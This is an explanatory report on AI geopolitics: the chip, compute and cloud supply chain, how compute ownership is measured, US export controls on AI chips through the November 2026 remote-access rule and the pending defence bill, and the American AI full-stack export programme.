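# National strategy, chip and compute independence, and global platform reach in AI leadership

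## What AI leadership is made of, from chips to users

Governments use "AI leadership" to mean a country's overall standing in artificial intelligence, which covers its chips, data centres, electricity and customers abroad as well as its laboratories. The United States, China, the European Union, the Gulf states and many smaller countries now have strategies to improve their standing. Most of these strategies rest on the same three claims.

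The first claim is that state strategy decides who leads, because public money, permits, procurement and trade rules settle which country ends up with the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The second is that a country cannot lead for long without control of chips and data centres, which provide compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. The third is that a technical lead becomes power over other countries when the leader has platform reach, meaning that those countries have come to rely on its models, cloud services and developer tools.

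A person can hold any of these claims without the others. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion this year. That figure might persuade a reader that compute decides who leads and that governments play little part. Chinese developers have found users abroad despite having a small share of the world's compute, which fits the claim about use better than the claim about chips.

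### Chips and the machines that make them

Every AI service depends on the layers of the AI stack: energy, chip-making equipment, chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the chain more finely, into 14 layers and 137 elements, and found no mention of a third of those elements in the 117 policy documents they reviewed. For most layers, the time earlier entrants took is the best available guide to how long a newcomer would need.

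A chip begins with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers started volume production with the technology in 2019. A newcomer might therefore need roughly thirteen years to get from prototype to volume production. It could take less time because the method is now known to work, or more if the newcomer cannot buy the German mirrors and lasers that ASML uses. Newcomers can more easily enter the market for tools that deposit, etch and inspect layers of material. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, report that the Chinese toolmaker Naura overtook Tokyo Electron and the American firm KLA in the Chinese market in late 2025, although foreign firms still hold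 about three quarters of that market.

Fabrication plants then make chips to other companies' designs. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A rival needs both the machines and years of practice in raising its yield, the share of chips that work. China's Huawei and SMIC make AI chips on a 7-nanometre process, a generation TSMC had in volume production in 2018. Goujon and colleagues estimate that TSMC's capacity for finer processes is more than eleven times the two Chinese companies' 7-nanometre capacity.

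An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea have about 85 percent of this market, and the American company Micron has the rest. The United States bars sales of this memory to China through an export control, a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending a technology to foreigners or giving them access to it. The closest available measure of how long a new entrant needs to catch up comes from ordinary memory. China depended entirely on foreign suppliers for it in 2015, and a decade later its national champion, CXMT, was shipping products two to three years behind the best. High-bandwidth memory is harder to make, and CXMT has yet to prove that it can mass-produce it.

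Chip design looks more open. Nvidia, the American market leader, accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, but Google has become a serious alternative since first putting its own chip into its data centres in 2015. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that Google holds around a quarter of all AI compute, most of it on its own designs. Reaching that position took Google ten years, with itself as a guaranteed customer. But even a designer with an excellent chip has to queue at TSMC and the three memory makers.

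An alliance, more than any single country, controls these layers. Goujon and colleagues score each bloc's position in semiconductors from 0 to 4, giving the United States 0.7, its partners 2.5 and China 0.6. The score covers tools, materials and fabrication but not design, so it understates the US position. It still shows why the United States needs the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan before it can treat chips as a chokepoint, a layer with so few suppliers that the state governing them can cut others off. China has a chokepoint at a lower layer, minerals. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, and a new rare-earth mine elsewhere takes about eight years to open.

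### Data centres, power and cloud

Data centres house the chips used for training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs the finished model for users. Cheap electricity gives a country only a limited advantage, because chips are the main cost and sell at similar prices everywhere. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled 85 countries for the World Bank and found that the cost of producing compute varies between them by only 12 to 20 percent. Modest problems with regulation, financing or trust can cancel out an advantage of that size.

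Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of data centres and concluded that the deciding factor is time to power, the wait before a site can operate. A one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American facility more than $500 million over its life, a bigger loss than if its electricity price doubled. The United States and the United Arab Emirates top their ranking and Germany comes last, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, and India could climb from fifth to second by building a year faster. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic.

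China has enough electricity to compete in AI but lacks the chips. Goujon and colleagues project that by 2030 it could power 280 gigawatts of data centres running American hardware, more than double the figure for the United States. Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power, which cuts the useful amount to about 110 gigawatts, but that would still be enough to match American compute.

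Cloud companies rent computing capacity to others. The biggest owners of data centres, called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta. All except Meta have cloud businesses. American firms spent ten times as much as Chinese firms on data-centre infrastructure in 2025, up from five times in 2022 and 2023. A newcomer with capital and a supply of Nvidia chips can still enter the cloud market within several years. CoreWeave, an American company that began in 2017 by mining cryptocurrency, now supplies some of OpenAI's compute.

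Most countries are only customers at this layer. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) divides countries into those whose public clouds have chips fit for training, those whose chips suit only inference, and a "Compute Desert" with none. A later count, described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions. Those regions are in 33 countries, 24 of which have the means to train models.

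### Models and applications

On an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, every AI model that has advanced the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models followed three to fourteen months later, according to Goujon and colleagues. Epoch AI's database lists 45 notable American models for 2025, 31 Chinese ones, and fewer than ten from any other country. China's strength is in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run.

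Entering frontier AI development is expensive even when the lag behind the leaders is short. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the cost of leading-edge models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so a country that raises enough money to build today's frontier model will probably be behind the frontier by the time it finishes. They call the United States and China "producer states" and describe all other countries as dependent to varying degrees. These include the middle powers, countries such as France, Japan, India and Canada that have substantial resources but no leading frontier developer.

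Applications are the products people use directly, from chatbots to office software with a model inside. A company can build one in weeks, but winning users takes longer, and American companies already own much of the world's social media and business software through which new AI features reach the public. Revenue reflects this advantage. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. But revenue is a poor measure of adoption, the spread of AI use through an economy, because a factory that runs a free Chinese model on its own computers adds nothing to AI firms' revenue.

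The US government wants foreign buyers to take all the layers together. Since July 2025 it has promoted full-stack export packages, which combine hardware, data, models, security and applications. Since autumn 2026 its programme names have used "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI. But the layers are not always used together, and a country that leads in one can end up supporting a competitor in another. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure that secures the American advantage in chips and cloud also gives Chinese models a platform to spread on.

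### Who has the compute

Researchers measure compute in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates these by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million Google chips that each run 2.3 times as fast as an H100 therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI put the world total at 17.1 million.

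There are at least three ways to decide which country compute belongs to. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a study from Oxford and Aalto universities, distinguishes between where the data centres are, the nationality of the companies that own them, and the nationality of the firms whose chips they use.

| Way of counting | United States | China | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the country's soil | 72% of AI compute since 2022 | About 10% | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
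| Owned by its companies | Over 70% for the five hyperscalers alone | Just over 5% | Epoch AI, end of 2025 |
| Built on its companies' chips | Over 60% for Nvidia; Google and Amazon supply much of the rest | A small but growing share, from Huawei | Stanford HAI, 2026 |

Each row gives a government a different kind of control. A state can tax, inspect or shut down a building on its soil. It can give orders to a company headquartered in its territory, even about machines abroad. The state that governs the chip vendor can withhold the next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so losing access to new chips matters a great deal. A country can have much more of one kind of control than another. Liu and Turobov link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain and activity on Swiss soil to one, while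 they link Vietnamese companies to one position and activity on Vietnamese soil to four.

The Chinese ownership figure is a minimum because it leaves out smuggled chips and computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would raise China's share by three or four percentage points. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel, Sherman and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Renting is also normal in the industry, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. No plausible correction for these omissions closes the gap between China and the United States. The remaining countries are even further behind, and together they host less than a fifth of the total.

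### Weaponized interdependence

The theory behind much of the worry about foreign suppliers predates the AI boom. Farrell and Newman (2019) argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global economic networks concentrate power, because newcomers connect to the hubs that already have the most connections and those hubs grow. A state with legal authority over a hub can then use it against everyone who relies on it. The state can deny an adversary access to the network (the "chokepoint effect") and gather intelligence from the traffic passing through the hub (the "panopticon effect").

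Banking is one of their two main cases. SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium, carries the messages banks use to instruct each other to move money across borders. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records and used them for surveillance of terrorist finance. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure, and Iran lost its usual means of collecting payment for oil. SWIFT readmitted many of the banks after the nuclear agreement with Iran. Its location in Belgium gave it little protection from American pressure in 2018, when it cut several of them off again after the United States had left the agreement, although European governments wanted the banks to stay connected.

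A state can exploit a hub only if it has domestic institutions that can use it and the target has nowhere else to go, which is roughly what Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, means when he places the bargaining advantage inside "a contained system". Lithography, advanced fabrication and high-bandwidth memory fit the theory closely. Cloud services fit both halves of it, because the operator can close an account and see who is renting how much, and American courts can order American companies to hand over data they store abroad. Open-weight models fit badly, because once somebody has downloaded one, its maker can neither monitor its use nor take it back. Farrell and Newman also raised the problem of overuse, since each exclusion gives the target and any onlookers a reason to build a way around the hub.

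### From "AI nationalism" to "sovereign AI"

In his June 2018 essay "AI Nationalism", the British technology investor Ian Hogarth predicted that as machine learning became more important to economies and militaries, governments would back domestic AI industries, block foreign takeovers and restrict the movement of talent. He also asked whether Britain would have been better off if DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had stayed independent.

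In 2023, Nvidia began promoting "sovereign AI", meaning a nation's capacity to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told governments that every country should own the production of its intelligence. Nvidia stood to gain from the idea because national data centres need chips. A government that buys Nvidia's chips gains domestic compute but becomes more dependent on an American vendor.

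Researchers use the term more loosely, for a country's ability to develop or run AI under its own control. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats this control as a matter of degree, from full domestic ownership to managed interdependence with foreign providers. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) documents that in policy the term can refer to anything from keeping data inside the border to a national cloud or a model in the local language. Because its uses vary this much, the term means little unless the user specifies which layer it covers.

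There are five main positions on how to respond to these facts. Advocates of denial want the United States and its allies to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, away from rivals, above all China. Advocates of export want as much of the world as possible to run on American AI systems before Chinese ones take their place. The Chinese position favors self-sufficiency in hardware and open models that anyone can adopt. Many governments outside the two leading countries want national or shared capacity of their own, so that no foreign government can cut off their access to AI. Their critics reply that such countries will gain more by using AI widely and managing their dependence on foreign suppliers than by paying for their own capacity.

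## The case for keeping advanced chips from rivals

Advocates of denial think the United States and its allies should not sell the best AI chips to China and other rivals, or rent them to those countries' companies. The position has supporters in both American parties. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argued in September 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the country should keep as large a lead as possible. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called China "our foremost enemy" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said the most advanced American AI chips were not for sale to it. The best-known advocate in the industry is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which competes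 with Chinese developers.

### How a small lead could grow

A developer with fewer chips can train fewer models, test fewer ideas and serve fewer users. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that came close to the American frontier at a low reported cost, and many commentators concluded that chips mattered less than the US government had assumed. Dario Amodei responded that month in the essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", arguing that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls every year for all developers, and that they spend the savings on training better models. If so, more efficient methods are most valuable to the developers with the most chips.

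China has enough electricity, but its domestic chip production cannot yet cover a shortage. Chips are therefore the input its developers would miss most, and the United States can withhold them if its allies cooperate.

The case is more urgent than one for an ordinary commercial advantage because AI may speed up AI research. Suppose two developers work at the same pace and one is six months ahead. The leader then builds a system that triples its research speed. In the six months the follower needs to build an equivalent system, the leader makes eighteen months of progress at the old pace, so the gap in research done triples. If the leader's next system speeds up the work again, the gap widens further. Amodei concluded that a temporary lead might become lasting.

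The example also shows a weakness in the argument. The follower is still six months behind on the calendar, because it gets the same acceleration when it reaches the same point. A lead of constant length is decisive only if the leader can use it to gain something the follower cannot undo, such as a military advantage. Otherwise the follower has to be kept from accelerating as much as the leader did, and advocates think a shortage of chips would do that. AI systems that do research run on chips, and so do the experiments they design. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could run roughly a tenth as many of these systems, so its research would speed up less and it would fall more than six months behind.

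The leader's advantage could fail to compound for other reasons. New ideas may become harder to find as fast as AI adds researchers, which would slow the leader too. The follower may steal the leader's model or learn its methods from published work. Denying China chips also gives it a reason to build its own chip industry, so the policy works best if the decisive years come before that industry matures. Someone who expects AI to transform research by 2028 therefore has a much stronger reason to support the policy than someone who expects it in 2045.

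### Weaker and stronger versions

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is an influential argument for chip controls by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It compares advanced chips to the material for nuclear weapons and argues that governments should know where the chips are, license their export and require security features that would let a chip detect that it had left its approved location. The measures are aimed mainly at terrorists and rogue states, and the three expect China to share the American interest in keeping powerful AI from such groups.

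This is a weaker case for denying chips to rivals than Amodei's. He wants the United States and its allies to hold so many more chips than China that they alone have the most powerful systems, at least for a time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also think that AI could accelerate its own development, but they warn that a state that saw a rival about to gain a permanent advantage could not safely wait, and would sabotage the rival's project with cyberattacks or, if those failed, strikes on data centres. They expect this threat to deter any state from trying to dominate the others through AI, and they call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

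The two versions require controls to succeed in different ways. A large lead over China depends on total compute, so some smuggling is tolerable as long as Chinese developers end up with far less than American ones. Keeping AI from terrorists requires tracking much smaller numbers of chips, wherever they are, and would still be possible if chips were sold to well-monitored Chinese companies. The stronger version also faces the objection about sabotage, because the better denial works, the more reason China has to disrupt American data centres or the Taiwanese factories that supply them.

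### How American law reaches a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its main measure of a chip is total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations the chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. It performs half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

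Exporters need a licence for chips above the threshold, so the policy for reviewing applications matters as much as the threshold itself. An applicant should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", but can win approval under case-by-case review by meeting conditions.

TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so controls that covered only goods shipped from the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US export law to items made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in plants that depend on American equipment. Practically every advanced fabrication plant has such equipment, so a chip designed by a Chinese company and made by TSMC can require an American licence. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* applied the same method to foreign chip-making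 machines and added controls on high-bandwidth memory. It exempted machines shipped from countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands.

### Four years of rules and reversals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), they covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 on the equivalent of total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia kept the processing performance of its A100 and H100 chips, slowed their connections, and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800.

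A year later BIS dropped the connection-speed test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by a trade law firm, describes two further changes. Exporters had to notify BIS before selling certain chips just below the new limits. They also needed a licence to sell controlled chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, so a Chinese firm could no longer avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was about 15 percent of the H100's. But the H20 read its memory faster than the H100 did, which made it useful for inference.

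In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended chip export licensing to most of the world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into three tiers. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, an exception let exporters ship advanced chips to 18 allies and partners. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained barred. Everyone else, including India, Switzerland and the Gulf states, faced national quotas of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027, with additional allowances for data-centre companies that BIS had approved. Orders of up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, did not need a licence, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

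The framework also included the first American export control on model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted open-weight models. Without this control, a rival that could not buy the chips might have obtained models trained on them instead.

The framework never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Industry and several partner governments had protested, and officials promised a replacement without saying what it would contain. For a year companies could not be sure which older requirements survived. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 in which BIS confirmed that companies still needed a licence to sell to Chinese-headquartered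 companies anywhere in the world.

Policy on direct sales to China was even less steady. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent.

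The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that announcement into a rule in January. It replaced denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP, which include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Under the text in the Federal Register, the exporter must show that the sales will not take foundry capacity away from chips for American users, and its shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

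Those conditions do little to reassure advocates of the stronger version of denial, since an H200 has more than six times the processing performance of an H20 and the cap rises with American sales. However, few H200s may be reaching China. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed H200, although it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

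### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Throughout these changes, Chinese companies could still rent chips they could not buy. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. A Malaysian data centre could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips and lease them to a developer in Beijing, as long as the chips stayed in Malaysia.

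The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule against this practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a BIS rule.

The rule still does not treat renting as an export. It requires a licence to ship or transfer a chip when the supplier knows that the chip will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In export law, a supplier "knows" this if it is aware of a high probability that it will happen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the most detailed of the law firms' accounts,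 gives the threshold for significant compute as 12 million TPP in aggregate.

That is about 760 H100s, few by the standards of frontier development. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that the Diffusion Framework used to identify the most powerful models. The threshold is less than half of what that framework would have let a single buyer in most countries import each year without a licence. A Chinese university group could still rent enough for experiments, but a company training a frontier model could not stay below the limit.

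Several provisions make the limit harder to evade. Data centres count as one if their operators have networked them to share resources and balance work. The control also covers a later change of use, so an operator that buys chips for local customers and then transfers them to serve a large Chinese tenant needs a licence at that point, even if it took no part in the original export. The rule can also apply to chips built into foreign products. Export law normally exempts such products if American parts make up less than a certain share of their value, but the rule suspends that exemption when the supplier knows about the prohibited use.

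A Chinese company might still rent from several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at each. It could not easily combine them for one large training run, but it could use them for inference, which divides well between sites. The rule's stated purpose, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to stop companies from using American chips "to train advanced SI models", but the threshold counts hardware and so applies to inference as well. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

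The rule also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion there "higher-than-normal". It restores earlier licence requirements for a longer list of countries that includes the Gulf states. In the five named countries, buyers and users with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they file regular reports, which Stan says are monthly. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. That may reduce smuggling, and it certainly helps American cloud companies. The exemption appears to cover only the country requirement, so an American owner that leased significant compute to a Chinese company would still have to consider the data-centre control.

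| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The data-centre control and the licence requirement for the five countries take effect |
| 30 days later | A conditional exemption for shipments already on their way ends |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already provided significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies must have a licence to continue |

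Chinese developers with existing leases have to worry about the last deadline. Under the rule, a data centre that misses it will "face future export restrictions", which threatens its supply of new chips. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's claims about the legality of earlier leases contestable, given BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014. The Commerce Department may also respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

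The rule also tightens the checks that foundries and packaging companies must make before treating a chip as outside the controls, which makes it harder for a Chinese designer to order AI chips under another description. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Framework, including the control on model weights, but keeps the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### The chip provisions in the defence bill

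An administration can undo any of these rules as easily as it made them, and the reversals of 2025 gave advocates of keeping chips from rivals a reason to want a statute. That year Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove one such measure, the Gain AI Act, from the annual defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a new attempt in July 2026 to attach three chip measures to the next defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so measures that might fail alone have a better chance of becoming law if they are attached to it.

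The attempt to pass new restrictions on chips for China gained momentum in the autumn from scrutiny of Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the plan on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that a senior House Republican released the text of the bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December.

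The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Case-by-case sales of the H200 could continue unless Congress objected. Chris McGuire, a White House official under Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. That would put the principle of the November rule into law and make it harder for a later administration to abandon.

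*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that governments should know where chips are, and the Chip Security Act reflects the same idea. The bill would require the Commerce Department to make companies either track the location of the advanced AI chips they send abroad or monitor inventories of them. According to Faisal, Nvidia has already announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

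The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. If they did not, the United States could impose the limits itself because the machines contain American technology. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened the bill to allow this with American permission. McGuire thinks it would still end exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China.

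None of this was law when the text came out. The House could vote within days, but the bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. If it passed by the end of December, the ban on Blackwell sales would last until at least the middle of 2028.

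## The case for spreading American AI systems abroad

The Commerce Department has one part that restricts who can have American chips and another that looks for foreign buyers. Advocates of export think an American technical lead is worth little if most of the world builds on another country's systems. They would judge the United States by how many countries rely on its chips, cloud services and models, as well as by the quality of its best model. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, proposed market share as the test of who was winning.

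The Trump administration made exporting American AI national policy on 23 July 2025. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed offering every layer of the American AI stack, and American technical standards, to any government "willing to join America's AI alliance". It called failing to meet foreign demand an "unforced error" that would send those countries to America's rivals. The same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export programme.

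### Why market share might matter

Developing a frontier model costs the same however many customers it has. A developer that spends $10 billion on one needs $100 from each of 100 million customers to recover the money, but only $20 from each of 500 million. The company with more customers can charge less or spend more on its next model. The effect is weaker in AI than in ordinary software, because every answer uses compute, which costs money. Chips also cost money to make, but Nvidia keeps more than 70 percent of its revenue after production costs, so each foreign sale helps pay for the next design.

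Customers also find it hard to switch providers. A government that has moved its tax records to an American cloud, trained its staff to use it and paid contractors to write software for it would have to redo much of that work. Local universities teach the tools that employers use, and regulators write technical rules around products they know. Executive Order 14320 therefore aims to spread American standards and "governance models" along with the technology.

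Advocates often point to telecommunications. In the 2010s Huawei, with help from Chinese state lenders, sold mobile network equipment at prices Western companies struggled to match. By the time the United States had persuaded its allies that the equipment was a security risk, many of them already depended on it. In 2020 Britain gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove it from 5G networks. Congress has provided about $5 billion to help small American carriers replace Chinese equipment. Consensus Drift's newsletter essay *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* connects the new export policy to the first Trump administration's Clean Network, which promoted trusted telecom suppliers and proposed financing to help them compete.

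The Huawei case supports the claim that switching is slow and expensive. But Britain did switch, so high costs may only delay a customer's departure. Switching is also harder at some layers than others. Replacing a data centre's chips means buying new hardware and adapting software, whereas a company that uses a model through a standard interface can sometimes replace it in days. This gives the United States a reason to sell the layers together, because Chinese competitors are strongest abroad in models, which are also the easiest layer for customers to replace.

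Advocates also expect benefits at home. *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, predicts that exports will bring manufacturing back to the United States. Whether they do depends on where companies make the exported hardware, and TSMC still fabricates most leading AI chips in Taiwan.

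### What goes into a full-stack package

The American AI Exports Program, which the government now calls the American SI Exports Program, invites groups of companies, or consortia, to offer a complete system to foreign buyers. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each consortium to cover five layers and include the biggest supplier in each, though one company can cover several layers.

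| Layer | What it includes | Main ownership or content test |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services | At least 51% US content by value, though the government can make exceptions |
| Data | Data pipelines and labelling | No company controlled from a country of concern, such as China |
| Models | AI models and systems | Owner at least 51% American, with exceptions for some open-weight models and foreign firms |
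| Security | Protection for the models and systems | Same as for data |
| Applications | Products for fields such as health, farming or government | Same as for data |

The hardware test is hard to meet because only value from manufacturing in the United States counts as US content. A chip designed in the United States but made in Taiwan does not count, and the high-bandwidth memory beside it probably comes from South Korea. However, the department accepts "reasonable efforts" to reach 51 percent US content and can approve a package that falls short.

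An American company must lead each consortium as its "anchor member". The consortium can include an open-weight model from a friendly country if an American company supplies the support needed to run it, but it cannot include a Chinese one. In exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" can provide the main hardware or the model, but only in a package for its own country. For example, a package for France could contain a closed model from the French developer Mistral, but a package for Brazil could not.

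Once the government accepts a package as "designated", American commercial diplomats can present it to foreign buyers, introduce its companies to officials and promote it at government events. The companies can also get referrals to federal lenders and faster reviews of their export licence applications. Under the executive order, the available finance includes direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and money for feasibility studies. A company selling to a country with a weak credit rating might need a loan guarantee more than a diplomat's introduction.

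Designation does not guarantee a licence or financing, and each agency applies its own lending rules. The department designates every proposal it considers to be in the national interest, rather than scoring proposals against each other, and it can still help companies outside the programme. IFP, a Washington think tank, thinks the government has diplomatic and regulatory tools that companies lack, but calls the programme's financial resources modest and doubts that officials can negotiate in every market.

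The buyer does not have to take all five layers. If a ministry runs a Chinese open-weight model on servers it bought through the programme, American companies earn money from the hardware but do not gain the users that export advocates want.

### From the launch to 33 packages

The Commerce Department launched the programme on 21 October 2025, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In November it gave companies more time to comment on the design. *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional by Dean Ball, who helped draft the AI Action Plan, reports a great deal of confusion inside and outside government about what "the stack" meant. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* described the rollout in March 2026 as delayed and sometimes confused.

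That month the department settled on two kinds of consortium, described in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium has a complete package ready for any suitable buyer, while an "on-demand" consortium forms for one foreign deal and supplies only the layers that deal requires. The department took applications for pre-set consortia from 1 April to 30 June and received 78, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

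The department had intended to check each application within 14 business days and decide on it within another 60 calendar days. On that timetable, even companies that applied on the last day would have had an answer by late September. The department did not announce the first 33 packages until 16 November. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) counts 19 companies leading them, including Microsoft, IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake. Several companies lead more than one package.

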